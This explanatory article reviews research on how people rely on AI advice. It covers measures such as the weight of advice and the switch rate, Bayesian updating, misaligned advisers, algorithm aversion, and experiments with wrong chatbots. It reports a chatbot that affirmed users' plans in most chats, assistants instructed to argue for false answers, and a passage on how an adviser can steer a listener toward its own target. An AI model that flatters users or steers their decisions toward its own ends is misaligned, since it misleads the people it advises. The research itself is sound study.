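# How people come to rely on AI advice, and how advisers can steer decisions

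## What counts as relying on advice, and how is it measured?

Reliance on AI advice is the degree to which a person's decision moves towards an AI system's recommendation. The system might score loan applicants, read mammograms or answer questions about a pension, but a person makes the decision. Psychologists and computer scientists run experiments on when people follow such recommendations and whether they end up better off. Economists have long studied the related question of what an adviser with its own aims, human or AI, can get a listener to believe and do. To measure reliance, researchers have to design studies that show how far the advice moved the decision, because ordinarily nobody sees what the person would have decided alone.

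Psychologists study how people take advice with the judge-adviser experiment, a design that goes back to Sniezek and Buckley's *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (1995). The "judge" is the decision-maker, who answers a question, receives advice and answers again. For example, a judge might estimate that Paris is 400 kilometres from Amsterdam by air, see an AI system's estimate of 500, and revise hers to 450, while the researcher records all three numbers. (The numbers come from a worked example in *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*.) The adviser can be one person, several people or an algorithm, according to *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022). Some experimenters pay the judge for accuracy.

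If a person's final answer matches the advice, the advice may have changed her mind, or she may have thought so all along. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that only a first answer, given before she sees the advice, separates the two. But Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that people may cling to an answer they have already given, and that many real decisions include no such step because the recommendation is on the screen from the start. Their own analysis therefore assumes a "concurrent" design, which shows the case and the advice together. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 asked for a first answer.

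### Estimates: the weight of advice

For numerical answers the usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In the Paris case, the weight is (450 − 400) / (500 − 400) = 0.5. It would be 0 if she had stayed at 400 and 1 if she had adopted the AI's figure. The weight can also fall outside this range. A final answer of 380 gives −0.2, a move away from the advice, and 520 gives 1.2. Researchers commonly set anything above 1 to 1. Some papers, including *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, use the absolute values of the numerator and denominator, which turns −0.2 into 0.2 and makes a move away from the advice look like a move towards it.

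The ratio is also unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate. Someone who starts at 495, hears 500 and ends at 505 has moved ten kilometres and gets a weight of 2; from a start of 400, the same ten kilometres would have given a weight of 0.1. If the advice equals the first estimate, the ratio is undefined. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) therefore drop the rounds in which the gap was under five units for one summary. For the other, they fit a single weight to all rounds together, so that rounds with a wide gap count for more.

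Averages also need to be read with care. A mean weight of 0.5 can come from everyone moving halfway towards the advice, or from half the people copying it and the rest ignoring it. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pension portfolios, the mean weight is 0.51 among the investors who revised and 0.41 when the 77 who did not revise are counted as zeros. Both figures are correct, so readers need to know which one is being reported. Comparisons between advisers need the same care. Researchers use them to detect algorithm aversion (taking advice less readily because it comes from an algorithm rather than a person) and algorithm appreciation (taking it more readily for that reason).

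### Yes-or-no choices: the switch rate

Many decisions don't let people move partway toward the advice. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence, then saw an AI's prediction with an explanation and predicted again. If the AI disagreed with their first prediction, they could only keep it or switch.

The measure here is the switch rate, the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the adviser's answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) lists it as the "switch fraction". Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance itself in nearly the same way, as the probability that the decision-maker picks the AI's answer when it differs from her own. The switch rate excludes cases of initial agreement because they don't reveal whether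 the person followed the adviser's judgement or her own.

Some studies instead report the agreement rate, the share of all final decisions that match the advice, which can make people look far more reliant than they are. Suppose a woman judges 100 cases. Her first answer matches the AI's in 70, and she switches to the AI's answer in 12 of the other 30. Her switch rate is 40%, but her agreement rate is 82%, and it would have been 70% even if she had never seen the AI's advice.

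Neither rate takes account of whether the advice was any good. For that, each decision has to go into one of four boxes:

| | She follows the advice | She rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| The advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. On this definition, a person relies on advice appropriately if she follows it when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong.

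In a yes-or-no task, exactly one party is right whenever the two disagree. Suppose that in the 30 disagreements the AI is right 18 times and the woman 12 times, and that she switches to the AI's answer in nine of the 18 and three of the 12. The nine cases in which she keeps a wrong answer are under-reliance, and the three in which she gives up a right one are over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues turn such counts into two rates. "Relative AI reliance" is how often she switched when she was wrong and the AI was right, here 9 out of 18, or 50%. "Relative self-reliance" is how often she kept her answer when she was right and the AI was wrong, here 9 out of 12, or 75%.

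Published rates of over-reliance are hard to compare because researchers divide by different totals. The woman's three mistakes are 25% of the disagreements in which the AI was wrong, but 10% under the formula that Raees and Papangelis list, which divides by all disagreements. Researchers also differ on whether to count cases in which she started with a wrong answer, the AI made the same mistake and she kept her answer. An older convention, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, counts these as over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues exclude them, arguing that nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI or on herself.

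### Following often and following well

A person with a high follow rate can make very good decisions or very bad ones. Schoeffer and colleagues show this with ten yes-or-no decisions, an AI that is right on seven of them, and a person who follows it on seven. If she follows the seven right recommendations and overrides the three wrong ones, all ten of her decisions are correct. If she instead overrides three right recommendations, she follows all three wrong ones and gets only four decisions correct. Her accuracy can therefore range from 40% to 100% with the same 70% follow rate.

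If an AI is right 70% of the time, someone who cannot tell its good advice from its bad, and so follows 70% of each, should expect to be right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. She would be right more often, 70% of the time, if she always followed the AI. So occasionally overriding the AI is not evidence of sound judgement either, because it helps only if she overrides wrong advice at a higher rate than right advice.

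Guo and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that the four boxes classify decisions in hindsight. Suppose an AI is right nine times in ten, a person alone is right six times in ten, and nothing in any case hints at whether the AI is wrong. She does best by always following the AI, yet the table counts her as over-relying in one case in ten. They propose comparing how often she switches to the AI's recommendation with how often a perfectly rational decision-maker with the same information would. She over-relies if she switches more often than that, and under-relies if she switches less. The gap between her results and the rational decision-maker's then has two parts, the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom and the loss from following it in the wrong cases.

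This seems a fairer way to judge the person than the table. But the researcher must know how likely the AI and the person are to be right given everything visible in each case, which is feasible for a laboratory task and much less so in a hospital or a court. To use the table, the researcher needs to know only the right answers. The table also counts the cases where both the advice and the decision were wrong, whoever was to blame.

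### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, the belief that an adviser is competent and means well, whereas reliance is a behaviour. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a bank client who distrusts her adviser but still concludes that his suggestion is her best option, or who trusts him in general but thinks he is wrong this time. Time pressure, perceived risk and confidence in one's own judgement also affect reliance, so Schoeffer and colleagues call trust neither necessary nor sufficient for it. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained of the AI's made-up facts and weak mathematics but still relied on it heavily, partly because they faced social barriers to asking a human expert that they did not face with a machine.

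Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire. Schemmer and colleagues had participants rate four statements on a seven-point scale, among them "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind." Such a score measures trust in the system as a whole, but people decide whether to follow individual recommendations, which differ in content and stakes. The score and the decisions are only loosely related. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the questionnaire score accounted for about 18% of the variation in how far participants followed the AI's advice. Even a score that predicted behaviour perfectly would not show whether the advice deserved to be followed, so *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of such scales, warns against treating a trust score as evidence of good judgement.

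*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) observes that records of real conversations with chatbots show what a user typed next, but mostly not what the user believed or went on to do. The terminology can also confuse readers, because many researchers use "trust in AI" to mean reliance itself, as Irlenbusch (2026) does in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments. When a paper reports on trust, it is therefore worth checking whether its participants made a choice.

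### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how much a person should change her beliefs in response to advice. It turns a prior (the probability she assigns before hearing the advice) into a posterior (the probability she should assign afterwards).

Suppose she is looking at a used car of a kind in which 30% have a hidden fault. An AI inspects the car and says "faulty". It is right about 80% of faulty cars and 80% of sound ones. Out of 100 such cars, 30 have the fault and the AI flags 24 of them; 70 are sound and it wrongly flags 14. That makes 38 flagged cars, of which 24 have the fault, so the posterior is 24/38, or about 63%. In symbols:

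P(fault | "faulty") = P("faulty" | fault) × P(fault) / P("faulty") = (0.8 × 0.3) / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

The answer is 63% rather than 80% because sound cars outnumber faulty ones and so produce many false alarms. If the AI had said "sound", 6 of the 62 cars given that message would be faulty, a posterior of about 10%. The two posteriors, weighted by how often the AI gives each message, average to the prior: 0.38 × 63% + 0.62 × 10% is about 30%. If she interprets the advice correctly, it can raise or lower her belief on a given day, but it won't move her belief in either direction on average.

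For numerical estimates, the rule gives the weight of advice. Liu and Sinchaisri assume that the decision-maker treats both her own estimate and the advice as the truth plus normally distributed (bell-curve) error. Her best final estimate is then (first estimate + k × advice) / (1 + k), where k is the variance of her own error divided by the variance she attributes to the adviser's error. The weight of advice is k / (1 + k). The woman in the Paris case settled on 450 kilometres, as if k were 1 and the AI were exactly as good at estimating distances as she is. If the AI's error variance were a quarter of hers, k would be 4, the weight would be 0.8 and her best final estimate would be 480 kilometres. Bailey and colleagues describe a weight of one half as rational, which is true under this formula when the two estimates are about equally precise and their errors are independent.

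### Senders, receivers and misaligned advisers

In the economists' models, the adviser is the sender and the decision-maker is the receiver. The sender sends a message, and the receiver updates her beliefs and acts in a way that affects them both. In some models, the sender can commit in advance to a signalling scheme, a known rule for what it will say in each situation.

A misaligned adviser has different aims from the person it advises. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a financial adviser who steers clients towards the products that earn him the largest bonus. He can be misaligned even if he knows the market very well and never lies, and his advice may be excellent when his interests coincide with the client's.

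Liu and Sinchaisri represent the adviser's aim as a target, the final decision it wants the receiver to make. The target may be the truth or something that suits the adviser better. Suppose the adviser in the Paris case wants her to finish at 450 and knows that she starts at 400 and moves halfway toward the advice. It should say 500, whether 450 is its honest estimate or a figure that serves its own ends. An exaggerated recommendation therefore does not by itself reveal a misaligned adviser.

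In the used-car example, if the AI belongs to the dealer and calls every car sound, its message carries no information and the chance of a fault stays at 30%. A buyer who believes the AI is right 80% of the time will apply Bayes' rule correctly but put the chance at about 10%.

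## Do people take AI advice more or less readily than human advice?

When asked in general terms, people mostly say they prefer human advice to AI advice. But when experimenters give them AI advice, they often follow it as much as human advice, and sometimes more. The research looked contradictory for years, partly because "preferring" an adviser can mean rating it highly, choosing it over another, or changing a decision because of its advice.

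### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

The case for aversion rests largely on *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. In most of its five studies, participants and a statistical model each used MBA students' application data to predict how well the students had done. Some participants first saw a series of the model's forecasts and how each turned out. Others saw a human's forecasts, or both, or neither. Everyone then decided whether to tie a cash bonus to the model's future forecasts or to a human's, which in some studies meant their own.

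Human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's in the student task, and 90–97% more in another task about airline passenger numbers. Yet participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it outperform the human. Dietvorst and his co-authors concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

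Logg, Minson and Moore found what seems to be the opposite in the six experiments of *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). In one, participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received an estimate and guessed again. Everyone received the same estimate, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. The average weight of advice was 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the human one. People also gave more weight to supposedly algorithmic forecasts of a song's popularity and of one person's attraction to another.

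The two designs differ in two ways that can explain the results. Participants in the weight-guessing task never learned whether the algorithm had been right, so they never saw it make a mistake. They could also move partway towards its estimate, whereas Dietvorst's participants had to stake their bonus on one forecaster, and choosing the algorithm often meant giving up their own judgement. That second difference seems to matter, because Logg and her co-authors found that the preference for the algorithm weakened when people had to choose between its estimate and their own. The preference was also weaker among experienced forecasters, who gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

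So a person can start out with a favourable view of an algorithm and stop using it after seeing it make a mistake. Neither paper shows that people have a fixed attitude to algorithms.

### When people favour AI

Qin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, pooled 442 results from 163 studies comparing responses to AI and to humans, with 82,078 participants in total, to work out when people favour AI and when they resist it. They propose that people favour AI only when they think it more capable than a human at the task and see no need for personal treatment. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives fraud detection and sorting large datasets as tasks that meet both conditions. In therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis, people want someone to recognise what is particular about them, and they resist AI even if they think it capable.

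The pooled results fit this account. People favoured AI when both conditions held (d = 0.27) and favoured humans otherwise (d = −0.50). Here d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual responses vary. Both differences are modest. If responses follow a bell curve and one person rates an AI while another rates a human, the AI gets the better rating about 58% of the time when both conditions hold, and the human gets the better rating about 64% of the time otherwise.

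The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* breaks the results down further. With eight outlying results removed, the averages were:

| | Little need for personal treatment | Strong need for personal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| AI seen as more capable | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI seen as less capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

AI fared about as badly when one condition was unmet as when both were. The researchers also sorted the tasks by how analytical or emotional they were, but this did not predict when people would favour AI.

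The account predicts averages much better than the results of single studies. Even in the top-left box, the researchers expect 80% of comparable new studies to fall between −0.14 and 0.67, so some will find mild aversion where the theory predicts appreciation. Because the meta-analysis compares tasks that differ in many respects, it cannot show that persuading people of an AI's competence at a given task would make them favour it.

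Its evidence is also dated. The newest articles are from 2022, so participants were mostly reacting to statistical models, robots and early voice assistants, and rarely to the chatbots people now consult. If people have come to think AI is more capable since then, the theory implies that they will favour it for more tasks. Consistent with this, *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025), a meta-analysis of 287 results from more than 119,000 people, found a small overall reluctance to accept AI that has been shrinking over time.

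Qin and colleagues also found that appreciation was stronger for physical robots than for intangible algorithms, and stronger in countries with low unemployment. Aversion was stronger in countries with high levels of education and internet use. Studies found more appreciation when separate groups judged the AI and the human than when the same people judged both. The most important finding for the question of reliance is that people were more favourable to AI in their attitudes than in their behaviour.

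### Judging advice and acting on it

Another meta-analysis, summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, makes a similar distinction between bystanders, who assess advice without having to act on it, and decision-makers, who must accept or reject it. Bystanders showed no significant preference between human and AI content, while decision-makers generally preferred the human's advice. In the summary's example, people rate a health plan written by an AI as highly as a human's when they don't have to act on it, but are more likely to adopt a plan that a human recommends. The preference for humans was weaker when the decision felt remote, for instance because it had little personal relevance.

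In *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice* (2023), participants judged advisers labelled as AI to be less competent, but there was no evidence that the label lowered their opinion of the advice. In the pilot for *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (2026), people who compared advice on moral dilemmas chose the AI's 57% of the time. Lay participants chose it 59.6% of the time, while MBA students were close to evenly split.

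Both meta-analyses compare different studies with different participants, so they don't establish that people like AI advice in theory but avoid it in practice. The studies that measure decisions may also deal with more serious or more personal subjects. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* codes each result only as a behaviour or an attitude, which groups choosing an adviser with following advice already received. Experiments on financial advice suggest that one of these behaviours can favour AI while the other favours humans.

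### Choosing an adviser and following one

People say they would rather ask a human than an AI about almost every subject. In *Me vs. the machine?* (2025), 283 people rated whom they would rather ask about each of ten topics, on a scale from 0 (AI) to 100 (human). The average rating was 62.87. They leaned towards AI only on technology and software (46.08), and preferred humans most strongly for dating and relationships.

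In *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, Musso and Kappes (2023) tested whether people act on such a preference. In two experiments, with 138 and 578 participants, people first rated their preference on the same kind of scale and then played an investment game with money at stake. In each round, they chose an amount to invest, received advice from an AI or a human, and then chose a final amount. The game lasted 32 rounds in one experiment and 26 in the other.

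In the smaller experiment, participants slightly preferred human advisers (an average of 56.78) but took AI and human advice to the same degree, with an average weight of advice of 0.43. The larger experiment replicated these results.

Musso and Kappes did find that people who strongly preferred one kind of adviser gave its advice more weight. The average preference of 56.78 was less than seven points from indifference, so the equal weights may partly reflect how mild most participants' preferences were. People's stated intention to take the advice predicted how much weight they gave it better than their preference did. That makes sense, since a preference compares two advisers and a participant in the game had only one in front of her. She could think a human would be better and still find the AI's figure worth using.

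These experiments therefore provide a good deal of evidence about how people respond to AI advice once they see it, but little about who would have asked for it. Outside the laboratory, people who prefer human advisers may never consult a chatbot.

In three experiments reported in *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025), 1,176 people received investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional, with real money at stake. They followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them. But when participants in one experiment could choose their adviser, most chose the professional. The paper's explanation is that people are unsure what AI can do until they see its recommendations.

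Unlike the participants who guessed weights from photographs, these investors received recommendations that actually came from different sources. They may therefore have followed ChatGPT more often because its advice was better or better presented, whatever they thought of AI. Similarly to the 2015 result, participants' appreciation of the AI weakened once they saw partway through how their investments were doing, because the outcomes distracted them from the quality of the recommendation.

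How readily people take AI advice can depend on the company behind the system and on whether a human is involved. *Advice from artificial intelligence* (2024), a review, describes a retirement-investment task in which people's use of AI advice depended on how trustworthy and expert they thought the firm was. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a field experiment on investment decisions, customers found the advice from an AI-based service more appealing when a human was involved, largely because the human's presence gave the advice more emotional appeal.

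### Advice in conversation

Investment games usually give advice as a single figure, but people now mostly get AI advice by talking to a chatbot. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared live conversations with AI and human advisers. The researchers entered participants in a lottery for £97, asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won, and promised to carry out the winner's decision. One group first discussed the decision in a text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, another did so with a fellow participant, and a control group decided without advice. After exclusions, 572 people remained, including those who served as advisers.

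Participants rated the AI's trustworthiness at 5.64 on average on a seven-point scale, against 4.35 for the human advisers, and found its advice more convincing (d = 0.91). Yet those who had talked to the AI gave £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 for those who had talked to a person and £30.40 for those with no adviser. The differences in the amounts given were not statistically significant.

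Although the difference between AI advice and no advice was not significant, the reported test statistics imply that the AI's true effect could plausibly be anything from a drop of about £10 to a rise of about £1. In the researchers' own Bayesian analysis, the data were only 2.4 times as likely if the AI had no effect as if it had one, which is weak evidence of no effect. The evidence that AI and human advisers had the same effect is stronger, with a corresponding ratio of 5.2.

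Participants in both advice groups named a provisional amount before the chat, and only five of them chose a final amount more than £50 above or below it. Because large changes were rare, the unchanged average is unlikely to be the result of large increases and decreases cancelling out. The provisional amount was by far the best predictor of the final one.

Maier and colleagues suggest that the AI had so little effect because it adapted to the person it was talking to. When they put the donation question to the model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, when it named an amount, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. The AI also affirmed the participant's plan in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisers, and never openly challenged a plan. An adviser that mostly endorses what people already intend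 to do can earn high ratings without changing their decisions much.

The trust ratings are hard to take at face value. Participants who felt their adviser agreed with them also tended to see it as less manipulative, whether AI or human. This correlation doesn't show that agreement made the adviser seem less manipulative, but it is a reason to doubt that people can detect a misaligned adviser by how manipulative it feels.

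Another limitation is that the human advisers were strangers recruited online, who wrote an average of 64.5 words per conversation, against 525 for the AI. The ratings show that people preferred ChatGPT to strangers who wrote little, but not how it would compare with a friend or a professional. Only 64% of the people advised by a human believed they were talking to one, although the researchers had told everyone that the study involved no deception. When the researchers looked only at those who did, the donation results stayed the same, and people still rated the AI as more trustworthy and more convincing. But three smaller differences were no longer significant: how annoying people found the adviser, how much they thought it exaggerated, and how far they felt the advice had changed their minds.

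Other experiments on moral and social choices have had mixed results on whether the source of advice matters. Maier and colleagues cite work by Leib and co-authors (2024) in which advice that promoted dishonesty made people more dishonest whether it came from a human or an AI. They also cite economic games by Babin and Chauhan (2026) in which people preferred human advice and behaved more generously after receiving it. Both used one-way messages, so the adviser could not adjust to the listener as ChatGPT did in the donation chats.

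The donation experiment instructed ChatGPT only to stay on topic and gave it no reason to push for a larger or smaller gift. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) instead told Claude Opus 4.6 to raise real-money donations by giving people concrete facts about what their money would achieve, and compared it with professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The small effect of a neutral, agreeable chatbot is a poor guide to what an AI adviser can do when it is trying to change someone's decision.

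## What do people do when the AI is wrong?

An adviser can lead someone to a bad decision by being wrong, even if it isn't trying to influence her. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking other evidence, either by acting on a wrong recommendation or by missing a problem that the aid failed to flag. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described it in the 1990s, in work that grew out of research on pilots and automated cockpits.

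In three recent sets of experiments, people with access to a chatbot followed a large share of its wrong answers. They followed fewer when they had money at stake or learned the right answers afterwards, but they rarely stopped following wrong answers altogether.

### Puzzles with a rigged chatbot

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants answered seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the test's best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people immediately think it costs 10 cents, which would bring the total to $1.20.

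Most participants could choose whether to consult ChatGPT (running GPT-4o, a model from 2024) on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest. It briefly explained each answer.

The first experiment took place in a university laboratory with 359 people, about a third of whom had no chatbot. The rest consulted one on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they gave its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% if it was wrong. The table shows the share of puzzles people solved in this experiment and in the third, which added payment and feedback. The two right-hand columns include puzzles on which people ignored the chatbot.

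| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The 80% figure overstates how often the chatbot changed people's minds, because Shaw and Nave did not ask for a first answer and many people would have given the chatbot's wrong answer anyway. The fall in accuracy is better evidence of the chatbot's influence. A wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by about 14 points, although people consulted it on only 53% of those puzzles. If it had no effect when people didn't consult it, consulting it lowered their accuracy by about 27 points (14.3 / 0.528). By the same calculation, consulting a right chatbot raised their accuracy by about 46 points.

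The chatbot also made people more confident. Those who had it rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those without it, and confidence was not significantly lower among people who happened to get more wrong answers from it. People without the chatbot overestimated their accuracy by about 20 points, and people with it did so by about 26.

Shaw and Nave call this pattern of adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which someone delegates part of a task but keeps thinking about it. They also consider it broader than automation bias, which they associate with specific errors.

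But the experiments did not measure how much people scrutinised the chatbot's answers. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, the researchers classed giving its answer as surrender (73% of cases across the experiments) and overriding it with the right answer as offloading (20%). Someone who worked through the puzzle, made the usual mistake and then found that the chatbot agreed would count as having surrendered. The results are therefore weaker evidence that people stopped thinking than that wrong answers made them less accurate, for which the evidence is strong.

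People who scored higher on a trust questionnaire were more likely to follow wrong answers. In the first experiment, people whose trust was one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. But they filled in the questionnaire after the puzzles, so relying on the chatbot may have raised their trust scores. People who did better on a short intelligence test followed wrong answers less often.

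### Time pressure, payment and feedback

In the second experiment, with 485 people, about half had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit lowered accuracy from 47% to 33% on a puzzle without the chatbot, and from 52% to 39% on the puzzles with it. Hurried people did not consult the chatbot more often (50% of puzzles, against 54% for people with unlimited time), and they followed its wrong answers about as often. Among hurried people who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy was 71% when the chatbot was right and 12% when it was wrong.

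In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants were offered 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and were told immediately whether each answer was right. This group rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for people without payment or feedback. They also followed its right answers slightly more often. Because the same people received both payment and feedback, the experiment can't show which mattered.

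Shaw and Nave conclude that payment and feedback reduce cognitive surrender. But the table shows that payment and feedback also made people much better at the puzzles without the chatbot, so they may have rejected more wrong answers largely because they could solve more puzzles themselves. Wrong answers from the chatbot lowered accuracy, compared with working alone, by 12 points without payment and feedback and by 19 points with them. Unaided accuracy was measured on only one puzzle per person, so the difference between 12 and 19 could be chance, but there is no sign that payment and feedback reduced the harm.

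### Giving up on "I don't know"

A person who doubts both her own answer and the AI's can decline to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) studied this option, which Shaw and Nave did not, in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, and a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, that nearly always got them wrong. Participants could query the model live in the first experiment, while the other four experiments used recordings of its answers.

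Access to the AI cut the share of "I don't know" responses from 36% to 6% in the first experiment, and from 44% to 3% in the second, a near-copy of the first. Across groups that were not playing for money, accuracy fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. People with the AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, so its advice must have replaced some correct answers as well as "I don't know" responses. Average confidence among participants not playing for money rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale in the one experiment that measured it.

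Three of the experiments offered half the participants 10 cents for each right answer, charged them 10 cents for each wrong one and gave nothing for declining. On those terms, it pays to answer only if the answer is more likely right than wrong. The incentive helped somewhat:

| | AI, unpaid | AI, paid | No AI, unpaid | No AI, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 7–11% | 14–17% | 27–28% | 27–33% |
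| "I don't know" | 1–2% | 2–8% | 17–35% | 21–41% |

The ranges cover the three experiments. In the two that let people choose whether to see the advice, paid participants asked for it less often, for instance, 4.5 times out of six rather than 5.3. In the third, the advice appeared automatically and payment still doubled accuracy from 7% to 14%, so paid participants must have rejected more of the advice they saw. Marcoccia and colleagues relate this to older research on automation bias, in which people followed automated aids less blindly when held accountable for accuracy.

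Even so, following the AI cost people money. In the first experiment with payment, people with access to it got 17% of questions right, declined to answer 2% and got the other 81% wrong. They lost an average of about 38 cents over six questions, compared with about 8 cents for people without it.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people who see a fluent answer lower their threshold for how sure they must be before answering. The paper's confidence figures also fit a simpler explanation, that people kept the same threshold but overestimated how likely the AI was to be right. Paid participants with the AI reported an average confidence of about 74, and someone who really had a 74% chance of being right should answer.

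That mistake is also understandable. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash the six questions, all three failed on the hardest but were often right on the other five. The researchers never told participants which model they were using, so anyone accustomed to leading chatbots had some reason to expect good answers.

### Can people learn that an assistant is unreliable?

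People usually consult the same assistant many times, so they have a chance to learn how far to trust it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants in four experiments answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant, in text conversations of up to five minutes, and answered those five again.

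The researchers instructed the assistant to argue for an assigned answer, and it succeeded if the participant gave that answer after the conversation. In the first four conversations, which gave the assistant a track record, the assigned answer was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the group. In the fifth, the assistant argued against the participant's first answer, so its success rate there is the rate at which participants switched to the assigned answer. After each conversation, the researchers told some participants the right answer and left others to judge for themselves.

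| Success of the AI in the fifth conversation | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: unsure participants, told the answers | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: unsure participants, not told | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: confident and correct participants, told the answers | 67% | – | 21% |
| Experiment 3: confident and correct participants, not told | 38% | – | 48% |
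| Experiment 4: mostly confident participants, told the answers | 90% | 55% | – |

The track record mattered only when participants learned the right answers. Without them, an assistant that had been wrong four times out of four was as persuasive as one that had been right every time. (The gap between 38% and 48% is not statistically significant.)

The study's design helps explain this result, because participants couldn't tell whether the assistant was reliable from how often it disagreed with them. Each participant had started out right on two of the first four questions and wrong on the other two, so an assistant that was always right and one that was always wrong each disagreed with them twice. Participants who weren't told the answers had to judge the assistant by its arguments.

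The arguments helped people somewhat in judging whether the assistant was right. Among participants in the third experiment who never learned the answers, the assistant won 81% of its early disagreements when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. But those who had resisted false arguments were no warier of the assistant in the fifth conversation. Arguing also made the assistant more persuasive. Conversations in that experiment succeeded in persuading people 42% of the time, compared with 17% for a one-line message stating the supposedly correct answer.

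Participants who did learn the answers still relied on bad assistants more than they should have. In the first experiment, they rated the always-wrong assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7 on average, yet 61% switched to its answer in the fifth conversation. On a question with two answers, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because people can pick the opposite answer. Some of the switching reflects how unsure participants were to begin with, since Jones and colleagues estimate that 40% would have switched by chance. When participants were confident and correct, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them to switch only 21% of the time, which was not significantly above chance.

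In the fourth experiment, some participants acted as advisers, with the same instructions as the AI to argue for assigned answers. When adviser and participant disagreed in their first conversation, before the adviser could have earned any trust, the AI persuaded the participant 83% of the time and human advisers did so 50% of the time. A perfect record did not significantly raise the AI's success rate above its initial level, so people seem to start out relying heavily on AI and rely on it less after seeing it fail. A human adviser's record made little difference, perhaps because many human advisers could not explain even a correct answer well.

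Participants were poor at working out why an assistant had been wrong. Those who had dealt with the always-wrong assistant in the first experiment rated honest error (an average of 5.7 out of 7) about as likely as an instruction to mislead (5.9), even though an assistant that guessed would get four two-option questions wrong in a row only one time in 16. People may therefore be slow to recognise an adviser that misleads them on purpose to gain from their mistakes.

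Jones and colleagues did not pay participants for accuracy, and their participants had only five short conversations with the assistant. People might learn better if they were paid for accuracy or used the assistant for longer.

### When is it sensible to defer?

Shaw and Nave's chatbot did not make people less accurate overall, even though about half of its answers were wrong. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot solved 71.0% of the puzzles when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. The paper doesn't give the exact split between right and wrong answers, but an even split would average to about 51%, compared with 46% for people without the chatbot. An even split also reproduces the overall averages reported for the third experiment.

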